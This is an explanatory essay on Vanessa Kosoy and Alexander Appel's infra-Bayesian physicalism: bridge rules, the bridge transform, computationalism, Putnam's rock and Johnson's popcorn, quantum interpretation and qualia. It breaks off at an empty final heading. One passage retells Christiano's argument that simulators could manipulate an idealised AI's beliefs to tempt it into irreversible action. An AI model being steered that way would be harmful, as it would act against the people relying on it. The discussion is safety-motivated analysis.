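# Vanessa Kosoy on which programs the universe runs, and what this implies for consciousness and moral patienthood

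## Why would a theory of agents need to say which programs the universe runs?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of agents, which are systems that form beliefs about the world and choose actions. It formally defines what it means for the physical universe to run a program, and its agents care only about which programs run and what those programs output. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published it in late 2021. Kosoy has worked since around 2015 on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. She has more than fifteen years of software engineering experience, and in 2022 she was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In April of that year, she explained the theory at length to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

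The theory bears on consciousness because many philosophers think that having a mind means carrying out the right computation. If they are right, a definition of "running a program" might help settle which minds exist and which things are moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. Kosoy and Appel had the narrower aim of repairing a fault in the standard model of a rational agent.

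### The Cartesian agent and its bridge rules

The standard model divides the world into an agent and an environment. The agent sends actions to the environment, the environment sends observations back, and nothing else passes between them. Kosoy calls such an agent Cartesian. The purest example is AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could implement. It considers every computable hypothesis about what it will observe and favours simpler ones by halving a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit in its description.

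A hypothesis of this kind has to predict the agent's observations, which physics alone does not do. A theory of quantum fields, for example, has no term for the pixels of one particular camera. The agent must therefore add bridge rules, which translate physical quantities into its observations and its actions back into physics. Talking to Filan, Kosoy called this translation "something monstrous". She and Appel suspect that it takes more bits to write down than the laws of physics do. That would be a problem for the case for preferring simple hypotheses, which rested entirely on the world following simple laws.

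Kosoy and Appel argue that extra bits of description can set back a learner that must act far more than one that only predicts. An ideal predictor makes only a limited number of mistakes before it predicts as well as any rival with a thousand-bit description. But suppose an agent plays a game in which it earns a reward only by entering the right password. A password of twenty binary digits adds just twenty bits to the description of the game, yet finding it can take about a million attempts.

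The oddest symptom appears when somebody throws a towel over the agent's camera and all the pixels go black. A Cartesian agent can then entertain the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until every pixel is black, after which the fine-structure constant (the number that sets the strength of electromagnetism) takes a new value. A physicist would dismiss this hypothesis because covering one camera can't change the laws of nature. But to the Cartesian agent, "all pixels black" is about the simplest event there is, so the hypothesis takes only a few more bits to describe than ordinary physics. The agent therefore remains seriously unsure whether covering its camera changes the laws of physics.

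Such an agent also has trouble reasoning about its own origins. People favour the theory of evolution partly because it explains why they exist. A Cartesian agent takes its existence as given, and its hypotheses start at its first observation, so it has no need to explain why it exists.

Kosoy's last complaint builds on an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and she concedes that it sounds absurd at first. Intelligent beings in another universe with simple physics could simulate our AI and write its simulated observations somewhere easy to specify, such as the spins of electrons. Their bridge rules would then be short. If this saves a hundred bits, the AI will think it 2¹⁰⁰ times likelier that it lives in the simulation than that it lives here. The simulators can choose when their version of events departs from ours, to tempt the AI into doing something irreversible. The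 argument concerns idealised reasoners, and how far it applies to practical ones is an open question.

### Looking for one's own code

To solve this, Kosoy lets hypotheses describe the world from no one's point of view, and the agent then finds itself in the description. An agent that is a program can know its own source code through quining, a standard programming technique. The code takes everything the agent has observed and done so far as input and returns the next action. Suppose that, under some hypothesis, the universe runs this code on the input "a red room". Then the agent exists in that universe and sees a red room, so an agent that really has seen a red room can count this in the hypothesis's favour. The agent can more or less ignore any universe that never runs its code, because it does not exist there.

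A theory of agents needs an account of which programs the universe runs. An agent can follow the instruction "find where my code is running" only if a general rule determines, for any universe a hypothesis might describe, whether that universe runs a given program. If the agent's designers had to supply a new translation from physics to programs for each hypothesis, they would be writing bridge rules again.

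Such a rule reduces the earlier problems. A hypothesis in which physics changes when the camera goes black would have to single out this agent in physical terms, which would lengthen the hypothesis by roughly the length of the agent's source code. Theories that explain how the agent came to exist gain an advantage, as they do in ordinary science. The simulators can still try their trick, but they lose the large advantage that short bridge rules gave them. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later development of the theory, states that a physicalist agent does not regard itself as inherently special.

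Kosoy and Appel had not proved that their agents learn faster than Cartesian ones. Kosoy told Filan that the article contained no bounds on an agent's losses, only ideas from which she expected simple bounds to follow. She also allowed that a Cartesian agent with access to a computer might discover physicalism on its own, as one hypothesis among others, but argued that anyone who wanted to predict such an agent's behaviour would still need the theory.

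### Knightian uncertainty and the form of a hypothesis

An agent inside the universe is smaller than the universe, so it cannot hold a complete description of it, and its list of exact hypotheses will leave out the truth. Kosoy's earlier work with Appel, infra-Bayesianism, deals with this through Knightian uncertainty, which a single probability distribution does not capture. The agent keeps a set of distributions and judges each option by the distribution under which that option does worst.

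Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6. A bet that pays $10 on heads has an expected value between $3 and $6, and the same bet on tails is worth between $4 and $7. A third option pays a certain $4.50. The agent compares the worst cases, which are $3, $4 and $4.50, and takes the certain payment. An agent that used the midpoint, 0.45, as the chance of heads would value the bet on tails at $5.50 and choose that instead.

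The cautious agent gives something up here, and Filan asked Kosoy why it should not just average over the set. She answered with an example of a stream of bits, one a day. The bits on even days follow a pattern that the agent could learn, while those on odd days follow a rule it has never thought of. If the agent treats the odd-day bits as tosses of a fair coin, but only a third of them are ones, the mismatch can stop it from learning the even-day pattern. If the true distribution is in the set, the cautious agent's expected payoff will be at least the worst case it calculated, a guarantee that the averaging agent lacks.

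A hypothesis in infra-Bayesian physicalism is a set of this kind, and it covers two subjects at once.

The first is computation. Γ (gamma), the computational universe, is the set of all possible ways to assign an output to every program. With two programs that each return 0 or 1, Γ has four elements. Only one element can be mathematically correct, but an agent with limited time cannot work out which, so it has beliefs about Γ just as it has beliefs about the weather. Some programs never halt and so have no output. Kosoy lets Γ assign them one anyway, which is harmless because the agent will never see evidence about it.

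The other subject is physics, represented by Φ (phi), the set of ways the physical world could be. These are usually whole histories rather than momentary snapshots. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one may describe the world in terms of particles, another in terms of fields, and a third in terms of tennis balls and people.

The agent has a joint belief over pairs, with one element from Γ and one from Φ. Suppose there is a single program, and a computer runs it and shows the result on a screen. The agent has no idea what the result will be but is sure that the screen will match the program's output. If we write the program's output first and the number on the screen second, every distribution in the agent's set gives zero probability to the pairs (0,1) and (1,0). The pair (0,0) gets some probability q and (1,1) gets 1 − q, where q can be anything from 0 to 1. Kosoy calls the program and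 screen entangled, though not in the quantum-mechanical sense. If a coin toss determined the number on the screen instead, the physical state would contain no information about the program's output. The bridge transform, the theory's central operation, uses this difference to derive a belief about which programs physics runs.

### Why value attaches to computations

The freedom to vary Φ creates a difficulty for an agent's goals. An agent might want paperclips when the best physics available to it describes only quantum fields, and next year's physics might describe something else. Its designers could attach to every hypothesis a translation from its physical states into paperclips, but that translation would be another bridge rule, with the familiar defects. For instance, adding that the fine-structure constant doubles whenever all the paperclips are red would make a hypothesis only slightly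 more complex.

Kosoy and Appel therefore take what they call a computationalist stance, which assigns value to the computations that physical processes carry out, not to the processes themselves. Φ changes from one hypothesis to the next but Γ stays the same, so an agent can state its goals in terms of programs and keep them however its theory of physics changes. A paperclip maximiser with such goals picks a model of physics in which "paperclip" has a meaning, and wants the universe to run the computations in which that model contains many paperclips.

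Filan drew out a drawback of this. He imagined a quantum world containing a computer that simulates a classical one, and a classical world containing a simulation of a quantum one, and asked whether the agent could prefer the first to the second. Kosoy replied that it could not. A simulated thing is worth as much to the agent as the thing itself. She granted that some will find this objectionable, though others may find it a relief, because it removes the puzzle of what separates a simulation from the real thing.

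Computationalism covers several claims that are easy to confuse. Kosoy and Appel's argument is about what an agent should value, and it relies on the convenience of a vocabulary that all hypotheses share. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* goes further and describes the theory as formalising the view that a thing exists if the universe instantiates a certain computation anywhere and in any way. A third claim is that a computation can feel pain. When Kosoy told Filan that an agent could care about a computation "which is a person suffering", she assumed that a suffering person is a computation, which the design argument gives no separate reason to believe.

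### Rocks, walls and popcorn

All of these claims assume there is a fact about which computations a physical system carries out, which philosophers have long doubted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates the doubt with a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 stand for 0, and T+1 and T+3 stand for 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101, as would a device that flips a bit at every step. The rock has therefore run the same program as the device, if running a program requires only a match between physical states and computational states.

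Hilary Putnam generalised the trick in 1988, arguing that any ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) that has no inputs or outputs, because one can always divide the system's history into pieces and label them to fit. The result is weaker for automata with inputs and outputs, but infinitely many rival automata still fit each system. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle maintained that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it had the same structure as the program. By the same reasoning, a big enough wall would run any program, including any that a brain runs.

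In 2017, Mike Johnson applied the argument to suffering. He imagined shaking a bag of popcorn. Under some contrived reading of the kernels' movements, the bag has just simulated a person being tortured, and under other readings it hasn't. Johnson held that a computationalist has no clear answer to whether torture took place. He was criticizing the Foundational Research Institute, a group that studied how to reduce suffering. Its co-founder Brian Tomasik had granted that nothing objective settles which computation a physical system implements. Johnson argued that if Tomasik is right, the question of which computations matter morally has no answer either, and two people who disagree about whether an animal or a machine can suffer have no objective fact to appeal to.

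Most replies deny that a match alone is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers and Jack Copeland required that the system would also have responded correctly in circumstances that never arose. The rock fails this test because at temperature T in the evening it would cool. Copeland also objected that Putnam builds his mapping when the answer is already known. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes the related argument, from computational complexity, that whoever constructs the mapping does the computing and the rock contributes nothing.

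These replies deal with the rock fairly well, but they do less to resolve ambiguity in things that plainly do compute. A circuit that gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high computes AND if high is read as 1, and OR if high is read as 0. Both readings are correct for every possible input, including those never tried. Searle expected that a tighter definition of computation could rule out the wall, but he thought the deeper problem was that someone has to assign the symbols. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, identifies two choices besides the meaning of the states: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and which of its parts serve as inputs and outputs.

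This is acceptable in engineering. *Computation in Context* (2024) argues that, once the context has fixed a way of labelling a system, whether the system implements a given computation is a substantial question. Consciousness is harder to treat that way. Percy points out that if the facts about computation depended on an observer, one person could change whether another is conscious by looking at them differently. He concludes that none of the computational theories of consciousness he examined avoids all three kinds of arbitrariness without giving up something its supporters wanted, though he does not conclude that such theories are hopeless.

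Kosoy's agent faces the same question for a practical reason: it cannot locate itself in the universe if every rock and wall runs its code. She presents the theory as a way to fix the problems of Cartesian agents, and the comparison with Putnam, Searle and Johnson is an inference from the formalism that she does not make herself. The comparison is tempting because no observer in her theory labels the physical states one by one. Each hypothesis includes its own account of how programs relate to physics and is judged against other hypotheses on simplicity and evidence. A hypothesis in which a wall runs WordStar would need a very long description, so it would do badly on simplicity.

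## When does the universe run a program, on Kosoy's definition?

Kosoy's informal test is that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. For a program that returns 0 or 1, an agent works out what its hypothesis implies about the physical world for each output. As Kosoy explained to Filan, the universe is running the program if the two worlds look completely different. If they look the same, the agent can't be sure that it is. If the physical possibilities partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that the universe is running the program.

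She applied the test to the agent in the red room. Given a red room as input, the agent's code returns an action, such as raising the left or right hand. If the hypothesis implies a different physical world depending on which action the code returns, it predicts that the agent will see a red room.

A program's output is fixed, but an agent that has not worked it out still has beliefs consistent with each possible answer. To suppose that the program returns 0, the agent keeps only the distributions in its set that give every other output zero probability. In the example of the computer with a screen, supposing an output of 0 or 1 leaves only worlds in which the screen shows that number. The two sets of worlds do not overlap, so the universe runs the program. If a fair coin toss determines the number on the screen, both suppositions leave the same 50/50 probabilities for what it shows.

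### The bridge transform

The bridge transform extends this test to all programs at once. It starts from a hypothesis Θ (theta), a set of joint distributions over pairs (y, x). The element y of Γ specifies what every program outputs, and x is a physical state from Φ. The transform adds a third item, α (alpha), which represents the manifest facts as a subset of Γ. It contains every assignment of outputs that is compatible with what the physical state encodes about programs. The smaller α is, the more facts are manifest.

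*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* illustrates α with the calculation 7 × 9. If every element of α gives the answer 63, the universe has run that calculation. If one element gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing physical can depend on which is right, so nobody can ever have entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or even laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. Manifest facts can also be partial. The physical state might encode that two programs have the same output without encoding what the output is.

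The bridge transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is a set of distributions over triples (y, α, x). A distribution θ belongs to it if it meets two conditions:

1. θ gives positive probability only to triples in which y is an element of α.
2. Take any function s that turns elements of Γ into elements of Γ. Replace y with s(y) in every triple, leaving α and x alone. Delete the probability of every triple in which s(y) is not an element of α, then ignore α. The distribution over pairs that remains must belong to Θ.

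In symbols, with elΓ standing for the set of pairs (y, α) in which y is an element of α:

supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ

pr χ (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ, for every s: Γ → Γ

Here supp θ is the set of triples with positive probability. In the second line, reading from right to left, (s × id)∗ makes the replacement, χ does the deleting, and pr drops α.

The requirement that α contain y ensures that manifest facts are true. The requirement about s formalizes the counterfactual test. Each s changes mathematics while leaving the physical state as it was. Deletion removes any change that contradicts the manifest facts. The physical state supposedly does not reflect the remaining changes, so each must lead to something that the agent already thought possible.

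Deletion can leave probabilities that add up to less than one, so Kosoy and Appel use "contributions", which are like probability distributions but allow such totals. If Θ contains a contribution, Θ also contains every contribution that is no larger at any point.

In the screen example, one claim is that the program outputs 0, the screen shows 0, and the program is not running. As a triple, this is (0, {0,1}, 0), because a physical state that encodes nothing about the output leaves both answers open. Suppose s changes every output to 1. Since 1 is in {0,1}, the resulting triple is not deleted, which leaves an output of 1 with a 0 on the screen. The agent has ruled that out, so the claim fails. The claim that the program is running is instead the triple (0, {0}, 0). Applying s again gives an output of 1, but 1 is not in {0}, so the resulting triple is deleted and no conflict arises.

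The method also applies to physical states more complicated than a number on a screen. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies it to a toy agent, consisting of a policy and a memory tape, that takes measurements in a quantum environment. The hypothesis sets the probabilities for each measurement using the Born rule, the standard rule in quantum mechanics, and assumes nothing about how the results of different measurements are correlated. The bridge transform then yields beliefs about which copies of the agent the universe runs and what those copies observe.

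Kosoy and Appel say the intuitive reading of their definition isn't what originally led them to it, and most of their case for it rests on its mathematical properties. For instance, ignoring α gives back the original hypothesis, so the transform adds no new beliefs about physics or mathematics. And if the agent treats the manifest facts as a physical state and applies the transform again, it learns nothing new about which programs run.

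### One program, worked through

Suppose there is one program, which returns 0 or 1, and the physical world can turn out in two ways, A or B. The agent has no idea what the program returns, but it knows how likely A and B are for each output.

| Physical outcome | Probability if the program returns 0 | Probability if it returns 1 | Overlap (the smaller of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
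| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The total variation distance between two distributions measures how different they are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, here (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5, and it always equals one minus the overlap. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* proves that the highest probability the bridge transform allows for "the program is not running" is the overlap. In this example the overlap is 0.5, so the program runs with probability at least 0.5.

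The proof uses the tampering function to turn every output into 1. This preserves all the probability θ gives to the program not running while A happens, because a program that isn't running leaves both outputs open. That probability now counts toward output 1 together with A, which the hypothesis limits to 0.3. Turning every output into 0 instead limits the corresponding probability for B to 0.2, so the total probability that the program isn't running is at most 0.5. This limit is reached when the program returns 0, "not running" has probability 0.3 with A and 0.2 with B, and the remaining 0.5 is on A with the program running.

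One machine that behaves this way tosses a fair coin. On heads, it runs the program and produces A if the output is 0 and B if the output is 1. On tails, it produces A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, regardless of the program. The chance of A is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the program returns 0, and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it returns 1.

If the two distributions have no outcome in common, as with the screen, the distance is 1 and the program is certainly running. If they are identical, the distance is 0 and the program may not be running.

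### Why no program is ever certainly absent

The coin-tossing machine runs the program half the time, but a machine that always runs the program and then adds noise could produce the same figures. With either machine, A comes up 80% of the time after a 0 and 30% after a 1, so a hypothesis that describes only A and B cannot distinguish them. The transform therefore sets a lower bound on the probability that a program runs, but never an upper bound below one.

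In her conversation with Filan, Kosoy traced this to refinement. The agent can never rule out a finer description of the world than the one it has, so it can never be certain that a program is absent. Even below quantum fields, there might be "sub-quantum-field thingys" that encode many suffering humans.

Suppose a hypothesis describes only a lamp that flickers at random, regardless of what some program returns. A more detailed hypothesis adds a chip inside the lamp that holds the program's output in its memory. The program may or may not run under the first hypothesis, but it certainly runs under the second. If the first hypothesis had ruled the program out, learning about the chip would have overturned the agent's conclusion. Kosoy and Appel want extra detail only to narrow what the agent thinks possible, so they accept that a hypothesis can establish that a program runs but not that it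 doesn't.

A refinement cannot reveal new programs if the fine detail it adds depends on program outputs only through the coarse state. An agent could fill in that detail at random without running any more programs, and Kosoy and Appel prove that the set of possible manifest facts stays the same.

This one-sidedness limits what such an agent can want, because the agent can never rely on a program not running. The 2025 revision of the theory uses a different transform, which can imply that a program is not running but loses part of the refinement property.

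### Why ordinary probability is not enough

The definition depends on Knightian uncertainty. Kosoy has said that for an agent with ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform degenerates and more or less all programs are always running. She says the universe is always running 2 + 2.

The reason is the tampering function, which can turn every output of a program into 0. An agent might give each output a 50% chance and be sure that the output affects nothing physical. The claim that the program isn't running fails the test even for this agent, although this looks like the clearest possible case of a program that need not be running. Turning every output into 0 under that claim produces a distribution in which 0 is certain, while the agent's hypothesis consists of one distribution, in which 0 has a probability of only 0.5. Any candidate whose probabilities add up to one passes only if the program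 is certain to be running, and the same holds with any number of programs.

An agent with Knightian uncertainty avoids this because its set of distributions includes one in which 0 is certain and another in which 1 is certain. It can therefore swap one output for the other and remain consistent with its hypothesis.

The sum 2 + 2 is a more extreme case, because everybody knows the answer. No distribution in the agent's set gives any probability to 5, so no tampering can test whether the physical world depends on the answer. The agent must therefore treat this result, and any other result it is certain of, as manifest.

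### The rock and the popcorn

Kosoy and Appel do not apply their definition to rocks or popcorn, so the conclusions here are inferences from the formalism.

Mike Johnson's example is a bag of popcorn that, on some contrived reading, simulates a person under torture. If nothing else in the universe runs that simulation, a different output would not change the probabilities of where the kernels land, because heat, moisture and collisions determine that. The total variation distance is therefore zero, so an ordinary physical account of popcorn gives no reason to think that the universe runs the simulation. The same argument applies to Putnam's rock.

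Only the key that translates kernel movements into the person's mental states would have changed. To write out that key, someone would first have to work out what the simulation does, so their notes would depend on its output. The universe would then be running the program, because of the notes. This fits the argument in *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* that whoever builds the mapping does the computing.

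Chalmers and Copeland's requirement also concerned what would have happened, but in different physical circumstances. In 1996 Chalmers showed that Putnam's argument can meet such a requirement if the system includes a dial whose settings represent the runs that did not happen. Kosoy's test varies the mathematics instead of the physical circumstances. Adding a dial does not change the test's result, because the rock and the dial would behave in the same way whatever the program returned.

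The definition also implies that the universe runs both AND and OR when a circuit computes AND on one reading of its voltages and OR on the reversed reading, so nobody has to choose between the readings. The output voltage would be different if AND had a different result for the circuit's inputs, and the same is true of OR on the reversed reading. Kosoy and Appel prove a general result that supports this. If a hypothesis makes one program's output a function of a second program's output, the first program runs whenever the second does.

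This permissiveness is a drawback for anyone who cares how a computation happens, because the definition requires only that the physical world depend on a program's output, not that anything physical go through the program's steps. A printed multiplication table meets the definition for 7 × 9, as does the grid of 63 objects. By the same reasoning, a stored record of what a simulated person would say could be enough for the universe to count as running the program that outputs those words.

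The popcorn verdict is too weak to refute Johnson. A distance of zero means only that the program may not be running, and the original theory never lets the agent conclude that it isn't. The verdict also assumes an ordinary hypothesis about popcorn. When Filan asked how much work it takes to specify which physical situations count as which programs, Kosoy replied that the agent starts with no commitment on this and uses evidence to narrow the possibilities. So its hypotheses include some on which the kernels' movements depend on the torture simulation. Once the popcorn has settled, someone can tailor such a hypothesis to fit every observation. Only the agent's preference for simplicity then counts against it, and Kosoy acknowledged that the article had not explicitly defined a simplicity prior for this setting.

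### Are manifest facts objective?

The bridge transform takes an agent's hypothesis as its input, so Kosoy and Appel ask whether there is an objective fact about which programs the universe runs. They write that at first glance there might seem to be none. If every distribution in a hypothesis agrees on some mathematical fact, the transform makes that fact manifest in every physical state. Suppose Alice knows that a certain program returns 1 and Bob doesn't. For Alice, the program is running in any world she considers, even one that contains only rocks, while for Bob it may not be. If a hypothesis is merely what an agent happens to know, then which programs are running also seems subjective.

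However, Alice is part of the physical universe. Once she has learned that the program returns 1, her brain state encodes that fact, so the fact is manifest in the world. If Bob knows that Alice is a rational physicalist, he must agree that her learning the fact makes it manifest, even if he doesn't know the output himself. Kosoy and Appel conclude that there is "possibly" a sense in which manifest facts are objective.

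The argument depends on Alice having learned that the program returns 1. If she had only guessed it, her brain would have been in the same state whatever the truth was, and Bob would have no reason to call the fact manifest. Alice would still treat it as manifest, because her hypothesis allows no other output. The argument also doesn't apply to the world of rocks, where there is no Alice to encode anything.

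Ignorance about physics can also affect whether an agent concludes that a program runs. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a screen shows either that output or its opposite, depending on the wiring. Each wiring has a 50% chance, and the program runs under both. If an agent merges the two into one hypothesis that describes only the screen, 0 and 1 become equally likely whatever the program returns, and the agent can no longer conclude that the program runs. Adding the wiring to the description restores the conclusion. Kosoy and Appel partly address this problem by having the agent apply the transform to each of its hypotheses separately and then average the results. This handles uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, but the problem remains when a single hypothesis leaves out the difference between two cases.

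Kosoy hopes to do better with a version of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem. Aumann proved that two rational agents with the same prior cannot disagree about a probability if their opinions are common knowledge between them. Kosoy told Filan that Cartesian agents don't really have the same prior, since each defines its prior from its own point of view. This is why the simulators in Christiano's argument might fool an AI but not a human with the same evidence. She conjectured that physicalist agents in the same universe would agree, because they do not privilege their own viewpoints. She has not proved this, and she and Appel listed it among the problems they did not clearly know how to approach. They consider the problem important for AI alignment, since an AI and its user cannot pursue the same goal if they disagree about which programs are running.

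Kosoy also said that the theory gives different agents a shared domain of truth, consisting of facts about which programs run and what they output. Two agents can share that domain and still disagree about what is true in it, which is why the theorem matters. Even a proof would establish agreement only between agents that use the same bridge transform. The original transform and the one in the 2025 revision can give different results for the same program, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* leaves it to future research to find a list of properties that only one transform satisfies.

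## What does Kosoy say about experience, and does the theory explain it?

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel represent having an experience as a run of the agent's own source code. The agent sees a red room if the universe runs the agent's code on a history of observations and actions that ends in "a red room". A hypothesis can imply that the universe runs the code on one history ending in a red room and on another ending in a green room. Kosoy told Filan that in that case there are two copies of the agent, and they see different things.

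None of this describes what red looks like, because the input is only a string of symbols. The definition is also looser than the everyday idea of seeing. Suppose an engineer uses a shortcut to work out which hand an agent would raise in a red room, and writes down the answer. The agent has never been near such a room. But the note would be different if the code returned a different action, so the universe counts as running the code on that input, and in the theory's terms the agent sees a red room. Kosoy does not discuss this case, but it follows from her definition. Filan asked about a similar case, in which an opponent reasons about an agent's code without executing it. Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesianism without the physicalist part already handles agents whose surroundings contain predictors of them.

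### Real and false memories

Since the input is a whole history, somebody could run an agent's code on a history that never happened. For example, an agent might remember pressing a button and seeing a lamp light up. A simulator in a universe where the button does nothing could run the same code on the same memory. If the agent has to allow for that copy when it decides what to do, it can't be certain from the memory what the button does. The same would be true of any other memory, so the agent could never learn anything with certainty.

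Kosoy and Appel solve this by having the agent take responsibility only for what it does at the end of a continuous history. Suppose the agent remembers seeing a corridor, opening a door and then seeing a red room. This history is continuous only if the universe also ran the agent's code on "a corridor" and the code output "open the door". A copy that remembers doing something the code would never do lacks a continuous history, and so does a copy that somebody starts up halfway through a life.

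Filan asked whether sleep or a general anaesthetic would break the continuity. Kosoy said it wouldn't, because the continuity is logical and the history picks up where it left off, whatever the gap in physical time. She and Appel add a similar rule for an agent that uses a computer to test its ideas about mathematics: it takes responsibility only in histories where the computer has returned true results. With both rules in place, Kosoy expects that an agent will do as well as if it had known from the start which of two universes it is in, provided it can find out through a harmless experiment.

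These are rules about decisions. Kosoy said that the agent treats a copy with false memories as something external that it does not control, but she did not say that the copy experiences nothing. The universe does run the agent's code on that copy's input.

### Identical copies

Kosoy's agents do not think they are more likely to be in a universe because it contains more copies of them. For them, the universe either runs the code on a given history or doesn't, and she told Filan that the number of copies is "not even a well-defined thing". Some philosophers, by contrast, hold that if one universe contains ten people exactly like you and another contains only one, you are ten times as likely to be in the first.

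Her argument starts with two servers in different rooms that run the same AI, which most people would call two copies. Moving the servers into one room presumably still leaves two copies. It is less clear whether there are two copies or one if a single computer replaces the servers and calculates every byte twice to guard against errors caused by cosmic rays. A computer with thicker wires raises the same problem, since one could think of a thick wire as several thin ones side by side. Kosoy sees no general way to tell one copy from two.

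This shows that the number of copies is sometimes vague, which is weaker than showing that it never matters. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, yet a million grains are plainly more than ten. The stronger conclusion is built into the formalism, because a manifest fact that the physical state encodes twice is still one fact. Kosoy has written that two exact copies definitely count the same as one, not twice as much, unless both take part in some larger computation, which is then a different program. On this view, if a thousand identical servers run the same simulation of a person's bad day, only one bad day occurs. Anyone who is sure that a thousand occur has a reason to reject the theory.

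### One world, and as little computation as possible

Thick wires also came up in an online discussion of unbounded utilities. A critic of the theory was confused, among other things, about how the thickness of a computer's wires relates to quantum amplitudes, the numbers from which the Born rule calculates the probability of each measurement result. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result happens in some branch of reality, and a larger amplitude somehow makes a branch count for more. On the Copenhagen interpretation, only one result happens, and the measurement selects it by "collapsing" the wavefunction, the mathematical object that contains all the amplitudes.

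Kosoy replied with her own interpretation, for which she had not yet written out clean proofs. She wrote that many-worlds is false and that the wavefunction does not exist. In her interpretation, reality consists of the results of all possible measurements. The Born rule determines the probabilities for each measurement but does not determine how the results of different measurements are correlated.

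The correlations matter because they affect how often a program runs. As a simplified example, suppose each of two measurements has a 50% chance of revealing what an agent's code returns. If they always reveal it together, the universe runs the code half the time. If they are independent, it runs the code three-quarters of the time, and if they never reveal it together, it always runs the code. The Born rule permits all three. Kosoy's agent judges by the worst case, and in the original theory running more programs never makes an outcome worse, so the worst case is the one with the least computation. She told Filan that it is as if the universe were "really lazy". In this picture, every measurement has one result, quantum randomness is ordinary randomness, and an agent splits into copies only in exotic experiments on itself. A drawback is that the interpretation is non-local, although she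 believes it is still compatible with special relativity.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, an article that Kosoy mentored, worked this out for a toy agent and found that the claim that only one copy exists is false in general. In the smallest counterexample, the agent measures a quantum system that is equally likely to give 0 or 1, then takes one of two actions. On the Copenhagen interpretation, the agent sees each result with probability 0.5. After the bridge transform, each result has a probability of at least 0.87 of being seen by some copy of the agent. These two probabilities add up to more than 1, so a copy that sees 0 and a copy that sees 1 must both exist at least 73% of the time.

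The extra copies appear because the hypothesis covers every possible measurement of the agent and the quantum system together, not just a reading of the agent's memory. One such measurement comes out positive two-thirds of the time if the agent's policy is to answer a 0 with the first action, and never if the policy is to answer a 0 with the second. That measurement alone raises the probability that a copy sees a 0 to at least two-thirds, and others raise it further.

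The article also proves a weaker result that does hold. If Copenhagen gives an event probability p, the highest probability that no copy of the agent sees the event lies between two bounds:

1 − √(2p − p²) and 1 − p

For an event with 1% probability, the bounds are 0.86 and 0.99, so probably no copy of the agent sees it. For an event with 99% probability, the upper bound is 0.01, so some copy almost certainly does. An agent that tallies thousands of measurements should find the frequencies that the Born rule predicts, because a badly skewed tally is extremely unlikely. The two interpretations differ for events of middling probability, such as the single coin-flip measurement.

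The article concludes that the theory yields "a form of many-worlds", with the advantage of assigning meaningful probabilities to sets of branches. It adds that the single-copy claim might still be true in the limit where the agent has many possible actions. In a later review of the article, Kosoy accepted that copies on different branches can coexist, though only some of the branches exist. Her original statement that many-worlds is false therefore needs qualifying. She called the work a milestone but said it needs rechecking for the 2025 version of the theory, in which running more programs can make an outcome worse. The step from "worst case" to "least computation" depends on the older rule that it can't.

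### Boltzmann brains and the word "qualia"

Kosoy ended her first account of the interpretation by adding, in parentheses, that Boltzmann brains don't have qualia, which she called another nice consequence. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience. A Boltzmann brain is an observer that forms by chance when particles fluctuate into the arrangement of a working brain, complete with memories of a life that never happened.

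She gave no argument, but the Born rule suggests one because it leaves the correlations between fluctuations open. The chance that a brain forms at any given place and moment is minute. If these chances were independent, a brain would almost certainly form somewhere, given enough places and moments. But the laziest arrangement puts all the fluctuations in the same rare outcomes, so the chance that the universe ever runs such a brain's program stays minute, however long the universe lasts. The rule about real memories suggests another argument, because a Boltzmann brain's history isn't continuous, but that rule only determines what an agent takes responsibility for.

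Even if this reconstruction is right, it does not fully establish Kosoy's claim, because a minute chance is not zero. Under the original theory, an agent can also never conclude that a program isn't running, so the lazy arrangement is only one of the possibilities the agent has to allow for. The reconstruction therefore shows at most that the agent has no reason to believe in Boltzmann brains with experiences.

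The remark also relies on an unstated principle that where the universe does not run the program, nobody has the experience. Kosoy relies on it again in her review of the quantum article, when she criticises the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation, which gives particles definite paths but has to treat one frame of reference as special. She objects that the experiences of people moving at close to the speed of light relative to that frame would then be "devoid of value", which she explains as their apparently having no qualia. She finds this consequence disturbing, which makes sense only if she assumes that such people do have qualia. In this passage, she treats having no qualia and having no value as nearly the same thing. She does not explain in either remark why running a program should involve qualia.

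### "A plausible guess"

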